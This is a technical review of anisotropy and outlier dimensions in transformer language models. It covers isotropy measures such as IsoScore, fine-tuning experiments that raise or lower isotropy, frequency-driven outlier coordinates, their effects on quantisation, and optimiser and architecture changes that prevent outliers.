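Older language software gave each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) subtracted the average of all such vectors from each one, then removed the few directions with the most variance. The resulting vectors did consistently better on word similarity, analogies, categorisation, sentence similarity and text classification. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), the average and the top directions reflected how common a word was, not what it meant. Removing this structure improved the results, as one would expect if it were a defect.

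In 2019 Jun Gao and colleagues described a similar problem in models that generate text, and named it "representation degeneration". They blamed rare tokens. To see how a rare token could cause trouble, write $w_v$ for the vector of token $v$ in the unembedding matrix and $h$ for the last hidden state. The token's score is $w_v \cdot h$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_v$. The gradient of the loss is then

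$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,h$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. Each training step therefore moves the vector of every wrong token a little way against $h$. A rare token is almost always wrong, so training pushes its vector away from one hidden state after another. If the hidden states have a direction in common, the vectors of all the rare tokens drift the opposite way together. Gao's group added a penalty to the loss to stop vectors from pointing the same way, and reported modest gains.

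*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), the best-known description of the problem, compared the hidden states of randomly chosen words in three models. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two such words, a measure of how closely their vectors point the same way, was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a "narrow cone", and found this surprising because older word vectors had benefited from being spread evenly across directions (isotropy).

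But the same study found that, after an adjustment for the high baseline, the hidden states in GPT-2's last layer, which had the narrowest cone, depended more on context than those in any other layer of the three models. This layer distinguished best between uses of the same word, which fits badly with the idea that a narrow cone limits what the vectors can express.

### Average cosine similarity and IsoScore

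The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ethayarajh's measure averages it over pairs of vectors:

$$A = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert\, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

An average cosine near 1 is supposed to indicate anisotropy, but it can also arise when vectors vary equally in every direction and share a large offset. Suppose we have vectors with 768 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. These vectors are isotropic, and their average cosine is 0. Now add one fixed vector of squared length 6,912 to all of them. The squared length of a typical vector becomes about 6,912 + 768 = 7,680. The dot product of two typical vectors is about 6,912, because the original vectors are nearly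 at right angles. The average cosine is now about 6,912 / 7,680 = 0.9, although the variance has not changed in any direction. Subtracting the mean returns the average cosine to 0.

Average cosine similarity can also miss anisotropy. If half the vectors are (1, 0, 0, …) and the other half are (−1, 0, 0, …), the average cosine is about 0 even though all the variance lies in one direction.

The problem with the mean occurs in real models. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Arora attributed the high cosine similarities among the token embeddings of GPT-Neo, an open copy of GPT-3's design, to a large constant offset that they all share. Arora thought this was inefficient, since later layers have to allow for the offset. The inefficiency may be very small, though, because a layer can cancel a constant with its bias terms, much as the toy network in the first section subtracted 10.

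William Rudman, Carsten Eickhoff and two colleagues proposed a better measure in *IsoScore* (2021). It starts from the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ along the principal directions, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the data are uncorrelated along them. The published recipe has several normalising steps, but they simplify to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}, \qquad \text{IsoScore} = \frac{n_{\text{eff}} - 1}{n - 1}$$

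Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions in use. IsoScore ranges from 0, when only one variance is above zero and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1, to 1, when all the variances are equal and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$. The formula does not include the mean, so the shifted vectors in the example above get a score of 1. A single extreme coordinate can make a whole set of hidden states anisotropic, because one large variance can bring the score down almost to zero. If one direction out of 768 has a variance of 1,000 and the others have a variance of 1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 3.1 and IsoScore is 0.003.

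IsoScore comes out too low when the sample is small. For example, 700 vectors cannot vary in 768 independent directions, however evenly the model spreads them. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) therefore introduces IsoScore*, which stabilizes the estimate using variances from a much larger sample.

They used IsoScore* to test the best-known remedy for anisotropy, Gao's penalty on average cosine similarity. After fine-tuning with this penalty, the last layers of three models scored between 0.004 and 0.007. For vectors with 768 coordinates, that is equivalent to four to six equally used directions. The penalty had moved the mean of the hidden states towards zero without spreading out their variance. The anisotropy in these models was therefore real, and the penalty had not removed it.

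### Raising and lowering isotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff next did to anisotropy what biologists have done to fever, blocking it in some cases and augmenting it in others. They took three existing language models, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, and fine-tuned each on nine tasks, which means that they continued its training on examples of the task. To the ordinary loss they added a term for isotropy, computed over the hidden states of all layers:

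$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^{*})$$

A positive $\lambda$ pushes the hidden states towards an equal spread, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them away from it. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning (before each arrow) with fine-tuning that lowered isotropy (after it). All figures are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | ALBERT | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
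| Sentiment, two classes (SST-2) | 93.08 → 93.08 | 92.40 → 92.65 | 91.36 → 91.42 |
| Sentiment, five classes (SST-5) | 54.23 → 55.02 | 50.00 → 50.64 | 49.48 → 50.13 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 90.28 → 91.41 | 89.49 → 89.51 | 87.40 → 86.25 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 71.34 → 72.56 | 62.24 → 62.53 | 56.82 → 58.05 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 86.96 → 87.84 | 86.51 → 86.76 | 83.68 → 84.17 |
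| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 89.98 → 89.97 | 90.44 → 90.36 | 89.57 → 89.67 |
| Grammatical acceptability (COLA) | 54.56 → 55.22 | 59.22 → 59.60 | 50.16 → 50.03 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 89.07 → 88.91 | 86.15 → 86.44 | 84.75 → 85.28 |
| Question answering (SQuAD, F1) | 90.32 → 90.33 | 87.02 → 87.76 | 83.23 → 83.69 |

Lowering isotropy with the I-STAR method raised the score in 21 of 27 comparisons, reduced it in five and left one unchanged. The average gain was only about 0.35 points, and many gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The runs with the isotropy term also had two extra settings to tune, which probably helped them a little. The results are therefore weak evidence that more anisotropy improves a model. They are better evidence against the claim that anisotropy does harm, because if it did, adding more should have lowered most of the scores.

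The runs with a positive $\lambda$ support this reading. More isotropy was generally associated with worse performance, most clearly in question answering, text implication and sentence similarity, though ALBERT showed no clear trend on two of the tasks. Gao's penalty also did badly, scoring below ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 comparisons.

This evidence is about whether trained models depend on anisotropy, not whether models need it to perform well. The three models had become anisotropic during their original training, and they had only a few passes through a small dataset to adjust during fine-tuning. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge this and suggest applying the isotropy term throughout a model's original training, which would be a proper retraining ablation. A model that was isotropic from the start might perform well.

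Isotropy could plausibly hurt on tasks like these because most of them require the model to sort texts into classes. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that isotropy is incompatible with clusters. Suppose two classes form clusters centred at +3 and −3 on one axis, and the variance within each cluster is 1 in every direction. The total variance is then 10 along that axis and 1 along the others, so an isotropy penalty would shrink the axis that separates the classes. This might interfere with training, but the argument doesn't prove that it must, because a classifier could in principle compensate with larger weights.

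### Where an even spread helps

Isotropy seems most useful when people compare a model's vectors directly. For example, a search system may rank documents by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the query's. If a shared mean contributes 0.9 to every cosine, the documents' scores fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale. Subtracting the mean spreads them out.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) cites earlier findings that reducing anisotropy helps distinguish the senses of a word, and that isotropic models may align different languages better. Some of these benefits may have little to do with isotropy. Rudman and Eickhoff point out that several methods meant to reduce anisotropy only subtract the mean, which doesn't change the variances. They think the resulting gains on sentence similarity probably have another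 cause.

The benefits don't extend to every use of the vectors. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies on this point. Mira Ait-Saada and Mohamed Nadif (2023) found that anisotropy did not harm text clustering. In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues adjusted transformers to restore isotropy and often found no statistically significant gain. Researchers continue to develop such methods, including a new one in *Shrink the longest* (2025) that is meant to preserve the clusters.

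An off-centre or uneven set of vectors can be a defect for someone who wants to compare them by cosine, even if it does the model no harm. That person can subtract the mean from a trained model's vectors, which takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged.

### Are transformers bound to be anisotropic?

If rare tokens cause anisotropy, models that work with characters or bytes should be mostly free of it, because they have few rare symbols. Godey and colleagues tested this by measuring average cosine similarity in four such model families. All were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes for both input and output seemed even more anisotropic. Speech transformers were anisotropic too, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers had some anisotropic layers, though MiT appeared isotropic. Most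 convolutional networks were isotropic.

These comparisons are evidence that rare tokens are not the only cause. They are weaker evidence that transformers are anisotropic in the strict sense, because average cosine similarity does not separate the mean of the representations from their spread.

Godey and colleagues propose that anisotropy helps attention heads focus sharply on a few tokens. They added a constant vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block and gradually lengthened it. The softmax weights became more concentrated as the vector grew, although short vectors had little effect. They also examined copies of a BERT model saved during training. In almost every head, the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions, while attention became sharper.

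The alignment of the averages cannot produce sharp attention on its own. If $\bar{k}$ is the average key, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ splits into two parts:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar{k} + q_i \cdot (k_j - \bar{k})$$

The term containing $\bar{k}$ is the same for every $j$, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Attention becomes sharper only if the queries grow along directions in which the keys differ. A drift of the queries could do this, so the proposal may still be right, but large dot products between average queries and average keys are not evidence for it. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlations and have not proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

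Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers also released copies saved throughout training. Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy to the final normalisation layer, which training had adjusted in a way that favours it. They also found that anisotropic models do not develop as earlier theories had predicted.

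One family of working models is enough to refute the claim that every transformer must produce anisotropic outputs, but it doesn't settle what happens in the earlier layers. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) found in *The Shape of Learning* that in decoders, the type of transformer Pythia belongs to, anisotropy follows a bell-shaped curve across the layers and peaks in the middle, though giant activations may account for part of that peak. A model could therefore be strongly anisotropic in its middle layers and nearly isotropic at the end, so both sides of the dispute could be partly right.

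Anisotropy also varies widely between models of broadly similar design. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six recent large models and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had about 60 times as much as the next most anisotropic model. This gap is hard to explain by self-attention, which all six presumably use, and suggests that training choices matter a lot.

### What 108 trained models showed

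Kulkarni and colleagues studied those choices directly. They were interested in the unembedding matrix, because earlier work on the smaller Pythia models had blamed a collapse of this matrix for a problem called saturation, in which a model gets worse towards the end of its training. As a measure they used effective rank. A matrix has singular values $\sigma_k$, which describe how strongly it stretches vectors along each of its principal directions, and its effective rank is

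$$R = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

They divided $R$ by its largest possible value to get a percentage. With four equal singular values, for example, $R$ is 4, or 100%. If one of the four makes up 97% of their sum and the others 1% each, $R$ is about 1.2, or 30%.

They trained 108 small models in the style of OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. The models came in six sizes, from 4 million to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, with 18 training set-ups for each size. The correlation between effective rank and loss was −0.70, so models with a more even unembedding matrix tended to predict text better, which was consistent with the old view. But models of the same size with nearly the same loss could have very different effective ranks. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, for instance, effective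 rank ranged from 40% to 80%.

The choice of training settings explains much of this, since it changes both effective rank and loss:

| Change in training | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches (more text per update) | Rises | Improves, then worsens |
| Stronger weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero) | Rises | Worse in the smallest models; moderate increases help larger ones |
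| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 0 to 1% | Rises | Worse |
| More training text | Rises | Better |

The last row is hard to interpret because the models trained on more text also used larger batches. When Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for training settings, the correlation between effective rank and loss shrank from −0.70 to −0.13, which is not statistically significant. Among the largest models, with 75 million parameters, the adjusted correlation was still −0.48, though this figure comes from only 18 models. The conclusion that effective rank barely matters may therefore not apply to models of practical size.

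The effect of batch size fits the idea that token frequency shapes the matrix. In a small batch, common tokens dominate the gradient and push many vectors in the same direction, while rare tokens contribute only occasionally. There was less support for another part of Gao's account, which linked degeneration to using one matrix for both input and output. In these models, sharing the matrix raised effective rank at all three sizes tested, for example from 74% to 81% at 28 million parameters.

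To examine saturation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model to match Pythia-14M. The designs differed only in that the OLMo model ran its attention and feed-forward blocks one after the other instead of side by side. Late in training, Pythia-14M's loss got worse while its effective rank dropped sharply. The OLMo model showed neither change. Another OLMo model, trained with small batches on less text, ended up with a much lower effective rank, but its loss did not get worse either.

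So a low effective rank is not enough to cause saturation. The evidence is limited because the low-rank model trained on only 8 billion tokens and may have stopped before any late decline began. Its rank also fell gradually, whereas Pythia's fell abruptly. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's side-by-side blocks contribute to the problem, but they have not tested this.

Low effective rank did correlate with worse performance after quantisation. At 4 million parameters, the loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. Models trained with weak weight decay did well at full precision despite an extremely low rank, but got much worse once quantised. The pattern was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million. Low rank may be a warning sign rather than the cause, since weak weight decay could do the damage in another way, such as by letting some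 weights grow large. Effective rank is still worth checking before compressing a very small model.

Hidden states behaved differently from the unembedding matrix. In the last layer, they had a higher effective rank, varied less between training set-ups and had low cosine similarity. Before any adjustment, a higher effective rank in the hidden states correlated with higher loss (0.77), the opposite of the pattern for the unembedding matrix. That correlation also nearly vanished once the researchers controlled for training settings. Findings about the unembedding matrix therefore can't be assumed to hold for hidden states. Kulkarni and colleagues did not examine the middle layers.

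### Why training might produce anisotropy

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose that anisotropy is a by-product of how gradient descent learns from text. Their account starts with common tokens, whose embeddings they found moved less during training than those of rare tokens. The correlation between frequency and movement was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, but much weaker in EuroBERT, whose developers had balanced its training data across languages.

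The account then assumes that the vectors in any small neighbourhood lie close to a curved surface. If a vector is a small distance $t$ from the centre of its neighbourhood, most of its displacement runs along the plane tangent to the surface at the centre. Only a part of order $t^2$, due to the curvature, points out of that plane. With $t = 0.1$ and a curvature near 1, the displacement is about 0.1 along the plane and 0.005 out of it.

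In a linear layer, the weight gradient is the output error multiplied by the layer's input, so directions in which the input hardly varies receive very small updates. Training strengthens the weights along the plane, later layers come to depend on the plane's directions, and the next gradients are concentrated there even more. The imbalance is greatest for common tokens because they stay closest to their centres.

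Bernas and colleagues tested the account on ten models. For each layer, they found the few directions in which the hidden states varied most during early training and used them as a stand-in for the plane. They then compared the gradient's strength along these directions with its strength along an equal number of others. The ratio was often above 10 in early training and usually smaller later. In the last layer of the larger EuroBERT, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 1.6, but at the input of the first layer of ModernCamemBERT, a French model, it rose from 225 to 419.

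This test is easier to pass than it looks, because a linear layer's gradient tends to be larger along directions in which its input varies more, and the researchers had picked their directions for that greater variation. High ratios would be likely even if the surface had no curvature. The comparison between models is more informative. EuroBERT, where common tokens were less tightly confined, also showed a weaker bias in its gradients, as the account predicts. But EuroBERT also differs from most of the other models in its training task, which is to fill in masked words rather than predict the next word.

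This account and the proposal by Godey and colleagues could both be true, because a by-product of early training might later help attention heads to focus. Training models on text with more evenly balanced token frequencies could distinguish between them. If anisotropy fell and attention stayed just as sharp, anisotropy would look like a by-product. If training produced anisotropy in some other way, or if attention became more diffuse and the loss rose, the case for a function would be much stronger.

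## Outlier dimensions: a few coordinates with extreme values

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that takes extreme values for most inputs. A handful of these coordinates can account for much of the anisotropy in a language model. In Pythia-12B, 36 of the 5,120 coordinates in the last layer are outlier dimensions. Massive activations, such as those in LLaMA2-7B, are different because they appear at only a few tokens.

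Researchers define outlier dimensions differently. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) ranks the absolute values of all activations in a layer over 50,000 passages and counts a coordinate as an outlier if its median is in the top 1%. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues, 2023) reports that Tim Dettmers and colleagues, whose 2022 work made the topic prominent, counted a coordinate if it exceeded 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens. The second definition can include coordinates that are extreme at only a minority of tokens, so results about "outliers" do not always concern the same kind of coordinate.

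### Deleting them

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reported the first striking deletion results. BERT normalises the output of each layer, then multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Kovaleva's group looked for coordinates whose scale and bias were both far from average in at least half of the layers. The standard BERT model has two such coordinates. Setting their scales and biases to zero in all twelve layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. The table shows the loss on Wikipedia text, with results for random deletions averaged over 1,000 draws.

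| Model | Intact | Outliers zeroed | Equal number of random coordinates zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

For RoBERTa, the perplexity rose from about 7 to about 2,600. But random coordinates are a weak control because their values are much smaller. A better control was zeroing the 24 largest biases in BERT-base, wherever they occurred, along with their scales. That raised the loss to 3.42, while zeroing the two outlier coordinates raised it to 4.53. Size therefore explains part of the damage, and the rest seems to depend on the outliers being in the same position throughout the model.

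In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues replicated the BERT result and found that the size of the outlier values correlates with how common the input token was in the training data.

In 2021 William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel called these coordinates "rogue dimensions" and argued that they obscure the quality of a model's representations. A large, nearly constant coordinate inflates cosine similarities just as a shared offset does. This is consistent with the deletion results, because a model can depend on a coordinate that distorts a similarity measure.

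### A constant push towards common words

Macocco's group proposed a specific function for outliers in the last layer. Let $c$ be the vector that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix, $u_t$ the row of that matrix for token $t$, and $O$ the set of outlier dimensions. The token's score splits into two sums:

$$\text{score}_t = \sum_{i \in O} c_i\, u_{ti} + \sum_{i \notin O} c_i\, u_{ti}$$

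The outlier values $c_i$ are large on most inputs and change little with context. In these coordinates, the entries $u_{ti}$ tend to correlate with how common token $t$ is. The first sum therefore gives common tokens roughly the same bonus on every input. In Pythia-12B, the bonus for "the" is about 5, which multiplies its odds against a token with no bonus by $e^5$, or about 150. When the model predicts one of the favoured tokens, the 36 outliers contribute about as much to that token's score as the other 5,084 coordinates combined.

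This is a reasonable starting guess, since "the" and "a" alone were the right answer in 7.5% of the test passages. But the model also has to predict rarer words. The outliers might lower the score of "the" whenever it would be wrong, or they might still raise it while the other coordinates outweigh them. To find out, Macocco and colleagues collected passages after which Pythia-12B predicts words such as "States". The outliers still added about 5 to the score of "the", but the remaining coordinates gave "States" an even higher score.

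They then zeroed the outliers in eight models, and counted how many different tokens each model predicted across the 50,000 passages:

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, intact → zeroed (%) | Different tokens predicted, intact → zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 → 34.3 | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 → 41.9 | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 → 41.8 | 8,034 → 12,030 |
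| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 → 41.0 | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 → 32.2 | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 → 42.5 | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 → 48.0 | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4 → 30.2 | 8,029 → 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. The ablation is also cleaner than most because no later block takes the altered vector as input. Zeroing the outliers therefore only subtracts their contribution from each token's score.

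The first five models fit the account, because without the outliers they predict a wider range of words and are right less often. The reverse experiment, which zeroed everything except the outliers, also fits. Pythia-12B then predicted only 195 different tokens, most often "the", but was still right 4.7% of the time. When the experiment kept 36 random coordinates instead, the model was right less than 0.1% of the time.

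The other three models don't fit the frequent-word account. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the scores of the tokens they favour add up to almost nothing. StableLM loses a lot of accuracy without its outliers but predicts far fewer different tokens, so they must be doing something else. Its accuracy loss alone would have looked like strong support for the account. BERT may be another exception, since Puccetti's group noticed that it tended to predict *more* common words after they removed its extreme dimensions, although they studied hidden layers and defined outliers differently.

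Copies of Pythia-12B saved during training show when the outliers appeared:

| Training step | Outliers | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy lost when zeroed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| 3,000 | 22 | 29.6 | 0.2 |
| 4,000 | 38 | 31.1 | 0.4 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 37.6 | 3.3 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 41.1 | 5.4 |
| 143,000 (end) | 36 | 43.0 | 8.7 |

The loss from removing the outliers grows as training goes on, even between steps 4,000 and 64,000, when their number falls from 38 to 21. If they were a vestige, that loss should shrink. But at step 500, with only one outlier, the model was already predicting common words such as "the", "and" and "of" too often. The outliers became responsible for this heuristic only later, so a network can have it without them, at least when it is still a poor model.

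### Are some dimensions specialised by subject?

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) propose in *Embracing Anisotropy* that extreme dimensions arise because parts of the network specialise in particular subjects. They tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using 50 questions per subject to find important coordinates and another 50 to evaluate them.

They began by zeroing one coordinate at a time in every layer. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered accuracy by an average of 14.6 points for Gemma-2-2B (from 56.5%) and 51.3 points for Qwen-3-8B (from 73.3%). These figures are somewhat inflated, because the same 50 questions were used to pick the worst coordinate out of thousands and to measure its effect. Qwen's accuracy also fell to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so zeroing the coordinate seems more likely to have broken the model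 than to have removed its knowledge of one subject.

Their second method avoids the selection problem by ranking coordinates by average size on the first 50 questions. Zeroing Gemma's top-ranked coordinate lowered the score on the other 50 by 11.4 points. To test for specialisation, they compared this with zeroing the coordinate of the same rank for another subject, chosen at random. At rank 5, zeroing a subject's own coordinate lowered its score by 3.4 points, and zeroing the other subject's lowered it by 1.9. At rank 20, the drops were 1.1 and 0.2 points. Some of the damage is specific to the subject, but at rank 5 more than half isn't.

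The rankings also overlap a lot. Eight of the ten top-ranked coordinates for high-school biology are also in the top ten for high-school mathematics, and coordinate 334 ranks first in both. It is most active at the BOS token, followed by words that name the subject, such as "biology" or "mathematics", and topical terms. Other coordinates respond to function words or to the exam's instructions.

The more convincing specialists are among the few dimensions that differ between subjects. Dimension 2106 responds to terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and its variance is 80 on biology questions but 34 on mathematics. Dimension 1046 responds to numbers and operators, and its variance is 92 on mathematics and 60 on biology. Neither is among the most extreme dimensions. Dimension 2106 ranks seventh for biology. Average sizes around that rank are between 11 and 17, compared with 115 for dimension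 334.

Roh and colleagues also tried strengthening the dimensions. For each subject, they took the average difference between hidden states on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Adding this difference only to the top-ranked coordinates raised accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 points for adding it to all coordinates. With 50 questions per subject, 3.1 points is about one and a half questions. They also reported the best result over all settings for each method, which inflates both gains. Steering one subject through another subject's coordinates would test specialisation more directly.

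The evidence supports the claim that a few coordinates are more strongly associated with one subject than with others. It doesn't show that extreme dimensions exist because of this specialisation, since the most extreme ones are largely the same across subjects.

### Why outliers make quantisation harder

Whatever outliers do for the model, they are a nuisance for engineers who want to run it cheaply. A simple way to store activations with $b$ bits is to round each one to a multiple of a fixed step:

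$$\Delta = \frac{\max |x|}{2^{\,b-1} - 1}$$

One outlier raises the maximum and so forces a coarse step on all the other values, as *OffQ* (2026) explains. Suppose the ordinary values lie between −3 and 3, and there may be one outlier of 60:

| Precision | Step without the outlier | Step with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.024 | 0.47 |
| 4 bits | 0.43 | 8.6 |

With 4 bits and the outlier, every ordinary value rounds to zero.

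Dettmers and colleagues reported that large outliers emerge systematically once models reach about 6.7 billion parameters. In their tests, simple 8-bit quantisation lowered OPT-66B's performance by about 42%. They handled the outliers separately at higher precision, which works but slows the model down. Their findings made outliers look like an unavoidable result of scale.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested that idea by training models with the same architecture but different training settings, mostly at six billion parameters. 8-bit quantisation reduced performance by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 1.36% at a weight decay of 0.001. Training in fp16 rather than bf16, a 16-bit format with a wider range, also made models lose more performance when quantised. Before quantisation, all the variants performed about equally well except one with extreme dropout (randomly switching off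 units during training). They used the best settings to train a 52-billion-parameter model, and quantisation changed its average score by less than 0.3%.

This shows that large models need not be hard to quantise. It is less informative about outliers, because no coordinate in any variant examined passed Dettmers's threshold, and adjusted thresholds did not clearly predict which variants were fragile.

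### Why single coordinates?

There is a separate puzzle about why the extreme values line up with individual coordinates at all. Every block reads from the residual stream through a matrix and writes to it through another. If $R$ is a rotation, then

$$W h = (W R^{\top})(R h)$$

so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the network's output unchanged. A strong signal could point in any direction. In a random direction, a signal of length 100 would put only about $100/\sqrt{1280} \approx 2.8$ into each of 1,280 coordinates. Yet Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer of a model with 1,280.

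The researchers tested possible causes one by one. Replacing the normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which made rounding errors an unlikely explanation. The researchers then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and their residual streams had no outlier coordinates. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates the blocks used internally when all the blocks shared one rotation, but only small traces remained when every read and write had its own.

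That left Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, as the main suspect. Plain gradient descent uses the same step size for all weights. Adam adjusts it for each weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The LessWrong post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that if you rotate a network's weights, train it with plain gradient descent and undo the rotation, you get the same network as without the rotation, but with Adam you get a different one. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had not compared optimisers directly.

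### Training without outliers

He, Noci and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, and also changed the architecture. They used an existing optimiser, SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it updates during training. They also designed an "Outlier Protected" block, which drops the usual normalisation, shrinks each block's output before adding it to the stream, and stabilises attention in another way, usually by normalising the queries and keys. They measured outliers with a version of kurtosis that is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and equals the number of coordinates if all but one are zero. The four models below each have 125 million parameters and were otherwise trained with the same settings.

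| Block and optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity before quantisation | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Adam | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected, Adam | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Either change greatly reduces the outliers, and the models with smaller outliers predict text slightly better even before quantisation. Larger models with the new block, trained with Adam, did as well as standard ones, and both had a perplexity of 13.9 at 1.2 billion parameters. At seven billion, the losses also matched, although average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the one with the new block. The seven-billion-parameter runs covered only six billion tokens, which is short for models of that size.

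In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the longest run. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using a different optimiser called Muon and two changes to the architecture. The model's excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, was 0.04, while standard models reached 1,819. At 4 bits it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. These scores measure how well the model performs after compression, so they are weaker evidence than He's results about whether outliers matter at full precision.

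Penalties on extreme values can work too. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) describes a one-billion-parameter model, trained with such a penalty, that was competitive at 4 bits with an ordinary 16-bit model. *TWEO* (2026) adds a term to the loss that cuts extreme values from over 10,000 to below 20, and its models match ordinary ones while training in an 8-bit format. Pythia-12B uses its bonus for common words even though that bonus hardly depends on the input. Independence from the input data therefore doesn't show that extreme outliers are artefacts of training, although *TWEO* argues that it does.

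Some ways of preventing outliers can slow learning. When He and colleagues raised Adam's $\epsilon$ in a standard seven-billion-parameter model, kurtosis fell below 10, but the model learned much more slowly. The change to the optimiser probably caused the slowdown, since the Outlier Protected model had equally low kurtosis without slowing down.

### How deletion can be ruinous and absence harmless

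The frequent-word account shows how both results can be true. Here are invented scores for two words in two contexts:

| Correct word | Outliers' bonus: "the", "States" | Other coordinates: "the", "States" | Total: "the", "States" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5, 1 | 4, 6 | 9, 7 |
| States | 5, 1 | 1, 8 | 6, 9 |

The intact model gets both right. Without the outliers, only the scores in the third column remain, and the model wrongly chooses "States" in the first context. The other coordinates score "the" too low because they were trained with the bonus present. In a network that never had the bonus, training would push the other coordinates directly towards scores of 9 and 7.

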